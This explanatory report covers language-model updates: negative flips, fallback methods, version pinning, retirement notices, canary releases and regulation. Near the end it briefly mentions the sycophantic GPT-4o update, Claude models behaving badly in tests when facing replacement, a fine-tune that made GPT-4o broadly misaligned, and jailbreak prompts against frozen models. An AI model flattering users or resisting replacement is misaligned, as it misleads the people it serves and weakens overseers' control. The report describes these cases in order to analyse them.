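An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, which cancels some of the error that comes from each model's random starting point. When Yan and colleagues replaced one ensemble of 16 small image networks with another, negative flips fell to 1.7% of all cases. As they added networks, flips kept falling even after accuracy had levelled off. But each ensemble needed about 16 times the computation of a single network, which would be prohibitive for a large language model. ELODI avoids this by training one model to imitate an ensemble. In tests by Ricci and colleagues, ELODI left 10.6% negative flips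 on CIFAR100, slightly more than their own method did.

Gated fusion, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines only the old and new models:

combined probability = g × old probability + (1 − g) × new probability

A small trained component sets g to a value between 0 and 1 for each input. If the old model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the new one gives it 40%, and g is 0.5, the combined probability is 65%. This is straightforward for sorting messages into fixed categories but harder for long answers, where the software has to mix probabilities at every token. The method also requires running both models.

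Selective fallback uses the new model by default and sends only the riskiest requests back to the old one. This can do harm too, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one answers correctly. In the shop's upgrade, there were 50 negative and 90 positive flips. If the fallback catches a share r of the negative flips and a share s of the positive ones, the net change is

50r − 90s correct answers

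Fallback therefore raises accuracy only if r is more than 1.8 times s. Sending back a random 10% of requests would fix five wrong answers but lose nine correct ones.

### Predicting which answers will break

Sheng and Lu looked for signals for choosing those requests. Their five main updates were Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated Llama 2 to 3 as a boundary case because the new model was much stronger. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (code).

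On the code tests, they found few negative flips to learn from:

| Update | HumanEval: negative flips / formerly correct | MBPP: negative flips / formerly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 12 / 115 | 29 / 248 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 15 / 125 | 40 / 296 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 17 / 86 | 26 / 257 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 10 / 43 | 17 / 121 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 17 / 67 | 24 / 186 |

The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. Likelihood drift is the difference between the average log probabilities per token that the new and old models assign to the new model's answer. If the average is −0.2 under the new model and −0.7 under the old one, the drift is 0.5. A related signal, token divergence, compares the two models' probabilities for many possible tokens at each step.

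A signal's score is how often it ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed correct. Guessing would score 0.5.

- On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other advance-warning signals rarely added much.
- On GSM8K, which has simpler mathematics, confidence was usually enough, with scores of 0.62 to 0.78.
- On MATH, drift and token divergence improved the predictions for three of the five updates.
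- On code, they improved predictions more often than any other signal, though not for every update. For Gemma on HumanEval, confidence alone scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

Sheng and Lu suggest that a model's confidence is a useful signal when the answer is a single choice, but less so for programs, because a fluent program written with high confidence can still fail because of one line. They also found that the old model's confidence only partly identified the questions that would break, and that combining several comparison signals rarely beat using the best one alone.

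These scores cover only questions that the old model answered correctly, but nobody knows whether it would answer a new request correctly. Without this restriction, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Low confidence also flags questions that the old model would get wrong, and sending those back to it doesn't help. Some comparison signals held up better, such as drift, whose score fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 for the Qwen 2 to 2.5 update on HumanEval.

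In three illustrative cases, the researchers sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model:

| Update and test | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught using a comparison signal | Change in accuracy with the comparison signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

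Only the Gemma case gave a clear net gain, and the evidence for that gain is weak. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 1.8-point gain is about three answers. The fallback repaired five negative flips and apparently lost two correct answers, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and it doesn't yet justify using fallback in a product.

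### What compatibility costs

One objection to all of these methods is that they slow improvement by preserving old behavior, and some results support it. When Yan and colleagues changed both the network and the amount of training data, ordinary training cut the error rate by 11.5 percentage points. Positive-congruent training cut it by only 7.1 points, while reducing negative flips from 3.6% to 2.3% of all cases. A developer using it would have given up more than a third of the improvement to avoid negative flips on about one case in 80.

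Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, shows how the price rises with the strictness of the rule. The starting model answered multiple-choice questions about pictures, and the update had to make it choose "none of the above" when a question had no valid answer. Zhang's method, ReFrain, scores whether each question is answerable and overrides the model's answer if the score is below a threshold. He set the threshold on separate data to limit the loss of correct answers. The test had 5,626 answerable questions:

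| Version | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.6% | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 |
| ReFrain, losses up to 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.5% | 140 |
| Same score, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 |

Forbidding any losses prevented most of the possible improvement, but allowing a few recovered a good part of it. ReFrain also can't correct the model's wrong answers to answerable questions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning corrected 33 of them.

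Making updates compatible doesn't always reduce overall performance. The margin method reduced flips without raising the overall error rate, and Irankhah and Arif found that alternating passages from the old and new search components on HotpotQA reduced losses and increased the net gain. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on overall performance for each update.

A developer can give up less accuracy for compatibility by protecting only the correct answers people rely on. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it keeps the correct answers that a particular user trusts, even if it breaks others. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the training penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average when it chose the best version for each user. The gains ranged from 3.9% for some users to 60.5%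 for another. A provider with a billion users can't train a model for each one, but it could give extra weight to a few kinds of request where an unexpected error would be serious.

The benefits and drawbacks of these methods are unknown for frontier-size language models. The training methods' results come from image classifiers and from simple models that predict outcomes such as unpaid loans. ReFrain's results come from a model with 3 billion parameters, and the fallback results come from models with at most 9 billion.

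### What a customer of a closed model can do

The shop can't change a hosted model's training loss or average its weights. It also can't use most of the signals Sheng and Lu tested, because they require the model's internal numbers or full token probabilities. If a provider returns log probabilities, the shop can at least calculate the new model's confidence.

A simpler kind of fallback needs only the text of the answers. In the shop's test, the new version did better on questions about deliveries and products but had 24 negative flips and only 6 positive ones on refunds. If the shop sends refund questions to the old version and everything else to the new one, it gets 840 + 24 − 6 = 858 right answers, more than either version alone. The shop should confirm this on fresh questions, since it chose the rule after seeing the results.

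The shop could also run each refund question through both versions and send the question to staff when the answers conflict. This would catch every negative flip on refunds, but it would require a second model call and some unnecessary checks.

The shop has more freedom with components it runs itself. If it gives the assistant the top ten passages from each of its old and new search systems, it keeps every relevant passage the old system found. On Natural Questions, Irankhah and Arif found that this also raised the net gain from replacing BM25 with BGE, from 1,177 questions to 1,274. But the assistant then has to read up to 20 passages, and the extra text could still change its answer.

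Sending questions to an old model works only while the provider keeps that model available.

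## Pinning, staged release, rollback and retirement

Providers usually promise not to change the weights under a fixed name, but they eventually retire every model, so anyone who builds on one has to plan for its replacement.

### What pinning fixes and what it leaves open

Pinning a model means naming one snapshot in every request instead of an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* contains an unusually explicit promise that the company will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and will release any updated version under a new ID.

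A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so the undated name claude-sonnet-4-6 identifies a single snapshot, while the similar name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version.

The promise does not cover the serving stack, so Anthropic may still change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the code that samples each token. When customers see unexpected differences under a stable ID, Anthropic tells them that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Pinning also doesn't protect against faults in the software around the model, as Claude Code users found in spring 2026.

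The API can change too. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. Google deprecated the same setting in July. Teams that run regression tests at a temperature of zero won't be able to do so after moving to the new API version, and will have to repeat each question more often to average out random variation.

People who use a model through a chat website usually can't pin it. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its web interface, they found no permanent version identifiers, so they could record only the visible model name and the time.

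### What the three largest providers promise

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | Dated snapshots | Every model ID, dated or not | Numbered stable models, until Google deprecates them |
| Moving names | Aliases, such as those ending in "latest" | Short aliases for models before Claude 4.6 | Aliases, such as those ending in "latest" |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised and image models, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Advance notice, with no stated length |
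| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer model |

Pinning a model version does not ensure that the next one will be compatible. *Backward compatibility*, a section of OpenAI's API reference, warned developers in 2025 that the same prompt could work differently with another snapshot, and advised them to pin versions and write their own tests.

OpenAI has the longest notice periods, though it allows itself to shorten them for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to be generally available models, which should get six months, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its list of retirements.

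Anthropic's six retirement announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days' notice, so customers should expect the minimum notice as the norm. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release, which gives customers more time to plan. The dates apply only to platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set their own schedules.

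Google's customers had the least protection in October 2026. On 8 October Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had become generally available on 13 August, and began automatically redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash that day. Google had promised advance notice of shutdown dates in *Gemini deprecations*, but its release notes contain no earlier warning of either change. It may have warned customers by email.

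A team that had pinned Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore got a different model after eight weeks. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the same upgrade made 4–5% of the previously correct relevance judgments wrong. Automatic rerouting keeps a product running when its owner has missed the announcement. That may be better than an outage for a support assistant, but a researcher repeating an experiment would be better off with an error message.

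Customers can also find conflicting information about retirement. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, pointed out that one Google page listed 20 October 2026 as the model's retirement date while another listed none. On 18 September, Google described its 2.5 models as "not deprecated". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 2 November and planned to reroute their requests from 1 December.

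### Releasing a new version in stages

Every pinned model is eventually retired, so a team that uses one needs a safe way to move to the next. Engineers usually expose a new version to real traffic in stages.

In a shadow release, the old version keeps answering customers while the software sends a copy of each request to the new one. Customers never see the new answers, which the team stores and compares with the old ones. If the assistant can issue refunds, the team has to block the new version's actions, or both versions might refund the same customer. A shadow release costs about twice as much to run, and it can't show how customers would react to the new answers.

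A canary release, named after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas, gives some customers the new version:

1. Choose a small share of customers at random, and keep each customer on the same version throughout.
2. Decide beforehand which measures matter, such as wrong refund promises, and how much worse they may get.
3. Run both versions at the same time, so that a sale or a holiday affects both groups equally.
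4. If the new version stays within the limits, increase its share, for example from 5% to 25% and then to everyone. Otherwise, return all customers to the old version.

In a blue-green release, the team keeps two complete copies of the system. Blue serves customers while the team installs and tests the new version on green. The team then switches all traffic to green but leaves blue running so it can switch back within minutes. Because the switch exposes every customer to the new version at once, many teams run a canary first.

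To roll back, the shop has to restore everything that worked together, so it should store the model name, system prompt, search index and client code as one numbered release. Otherwise, the old model may be run with a prompt that someone has since rewritten for the new one, and may not work well with it. Some effects remain after a rollback. The shop can't easily take back a refund, and if the assistant stores notes about customers, the old version will read whatever the new one wrote.

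A company that runs open-weight models itself has to test the serving stack as well. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from IBM and Red Hat does this. The team starts with the model on a few graphics processors, records agents doing realistic tasks, and replays the recordings at increasing load to decide how much hardware it needs. Before release, the team runs the complete system with real agents and compares its success rate with the previous version's. After release, it compares live results with the previous version's and corrects, reverses or knowingly accepts any change.

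On these recordings, the four models the team tested could handle only about half as many simultaneous sessions as on publicly available recordings, with about 60% of the throughput. A company that had planned its hardware from the public recordings could have released a good model and then found it too slow for its users. Replaying was also more repeatable than running the agents again. At the 95th percentile of differences from the original session, a replay used 1.18 times as many input tokens, while a live rerun used up to 4.98 times as many.

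### How long a canary has to run

Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests, and the shop wants to know if the new one fails on 1.5%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of requests needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the 80% power:

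n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

With 7,700 requests in each group, the shop should expect about 77 failures from the old version and 116 from the new one.

If the groups differ in size, the larger one gives a more precise estimate, so the canary group can be somewhat smaller. For a shop with 1,000 requests a day:

| Share on the new version | Canary requests needed | Days needed | Extra failures if the new version is worse |
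|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,800 | 96 | 24 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 7,700 | 15 | 39 |

A 10% canary would take 50 of the 60 days in Anthropic's minimum notice, leaving ten to choose a replacement and revise the prompt. Small businesses may therefore have to give many customers the new version early or accept detecting only large regressions.

A provider with 100 million answers a day could send 0.1% of them to a canary and have enough data within about an hour. It should still run the canary for longer, because people ask different questions at night and at weekends. Detecting rare failures takes far more data. For a rise from 1 to 1.5 failures per 100,000 requests, each group would need about 7.8 million requests.

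The formula assumes independent requests. If one customer sends ten similar questions and the assistant fails on all of them, the shop learns less than it would from one failure each with ten customers. The formula also assumes the shop checks the result once. If it checks five times during the trial and stops at the first significant difference, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

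### Harms that develop slowly

A canary can measure only what changes while it runs. Suppose 60% of the shop's customers check the assistant's answers against the help pages. A new version sounds so friendly and certain that this share falls by one percentage point a week. After two weeks the share is 58%, a drop the shop would probably overlook. After six months it is 34%, and most customers no longer notice when the assistant is wrong.

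The usual measures may even improve. Customers who rely on the assistant more will probably use it more often and contact staff less, and both look like success. Users also liked the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial.

Some effects, such as attachment to a chatbot, may take months to appear. Fortune (2026) describes GPT-4o users who had formed personal relationships with the model. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made the user feel it. A short trial might have recorded only high satisfaction.

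The shop could keep a small random group on the old version for several months after the release and compare how often each group checks answers or asks staff for help. The old version must stay available for this, and everyone else is exposed to the harm in the meantime. It also works only if the shop has thought to measure reliance.

### The release rules OpenAI and Anthropic adopted

OpenAI released the sycophancy update of April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. To address this, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers test some releases early, give more weight to the judgment of testers who talk to the model themselves, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

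Anthropic's rules after April 2026 apply more directly to the software around the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, more employees will use exactly the same build of Claude Code as the public. Every change to the system prompt has to pass a broad set of tests for each model. For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic plans gradual releases and soak periods, during which it keeps a change in limited use before releasing it more widely.

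A soak period, for example, would have given users more time to return to old sessions, which is when the lost-reasoning bug appeared. But outsiders have little way to check whether either company keeps these promises.

### The three retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After a backlash, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman promised ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI (2026) explains that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

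On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. Business customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers configure themselves.

The API had a different timetable:

| GPT-4o in the API | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The alias chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
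| Snapshot of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

A business that had pinned the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o could keep using it for 11 months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most people. Since then, OpenAI has given varying notice before removing models from ChatGPT. On 28 May 2026, it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5.

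The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A team that started testing early, as both OpenAI and Anthropic advise, would have tested a model that OpenAI later stopped recommending.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model have a harder problem, because their version shuts down with the model it came from. A fine-tuned GPT-4o will stop working on 14 January 2027. Eight days earlier, OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from customers who can still start them on its self-service platform. Those customers can't repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model, so they will have to get similar results from a prompt or move to another provider.

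OpenAI is also retiring some of its testing tools. Its Evals platform, where customers could store and run their test questions, was due to close on 30 November 2026, so the shop should keep its regression suite in its own files.

### Whether providers should keep old versions running

Anyone who has built on a particular model benefits from stability, because each forced migration means new tests, revised prompts and some errors on inputs the old model handled correctly, even if the new model is better on average. Researchers also need old models to repeat published experiments. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model so that its behaviour would not change after researchers had published results. Kirgis and colleagues' contradictory results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" illustrate the need for such a snapshot.

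The main argument for retiring old models is cost. A large model occupies many chips even when few people use it, because its weights have to stay in memory. If a group of chips that could answer 1,000 requests a minute receives only ten, each answer costs about a hundred times as much as it would at full capacity. OpenAI said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people.

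Capacity was scarce in 2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's API had recently been available 98.95% of the time, compared with a cloud-industry standard of 99.99%. Over a month, that is about seven and a half hours of downtime instead of four minutes. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Customers who ask to keep an old model are in effect asking for chips that could make the newer ones more reliable.

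Old models can also be a security risk. If someone publishes a prompt that gets round a frozen model's safeguards, the prompt will keep working, because the provider can't retrain the model to resist it without breaking the promise not to change the weights. The provider can block the attack with a classifier outside the model instead. This is a good reason to exclude safety classifiers from the promise of stability, even though a stricter classifier may start to refuse ordinary questions.

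OpenAI and GPT-4o users disagreed about whether the model's old behaviour was worth preserving. Users who had formed relationships with GPT-4o saw the guardrails in newer models as a regression, but according to Fortune, OpenAI had added those guardrails to discourage that kind of relationship and to detect possible health problems.

There are compromises between keeping an old model available to everyone and retiring it completely. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so that they can use a model after its shutdown date, which makes the people who want the old version pay for it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make old models available again at some point. It acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate, interrupts comparative research, and possibly puts the models' own welfare at risk. It also acknowledges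 a safety risk, since some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

Preserved weights would let researchers repeat an old experiment if Anthropic later gave them access, but they don't help a shop whose AI assistant stopped working on the retirement date. A longer and more predictable notice period would probably help most businesses more than permanent access, since few want to use the same model forever.

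### When an update counts as a new product in law

Regulators face the same problem when they approve a product whose model will change. If every update needs a new approval, makers may leave known faults in place, but if none does, the original approval soon means little.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. Makers of medical devices normally have to file a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The agency's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

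- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the required performance and the way the update reaches users;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

For example, a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might have a plan that lets its maker retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker can release the retrained version without another submission only if it meets the agreed accuracy on a separate set of scans. A version that also looks for tumours would need its own review because it would have a new purpose. A maker that built such a device on a hosted model would need the provider's cooperation, because an unannounced change to the model would not have gone through the protocol.

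The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new assessment. The term covers a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes on the provider's duties. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

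This test concerns compliance rather than individual answers. Suppose an employer's ranking system moves to a new model that is more accurate overall but wrongly rejects some applicants whom the old one accepted. These negative flips would make the update a substantial modification only if they affected compliance with a requirement such as accuracy or data quality.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The new provider's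 duties cover only the modification. The guidelines treat later training by the original provider as part of the same model's life, so a release like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would not count as a new model.

The threshold is easy to apply but is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so a company that trained all of the model's weights further would need about 470 billion more to reach a third of the original computation. But Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 short examples, and the changes to Grok's system prompt required no training.
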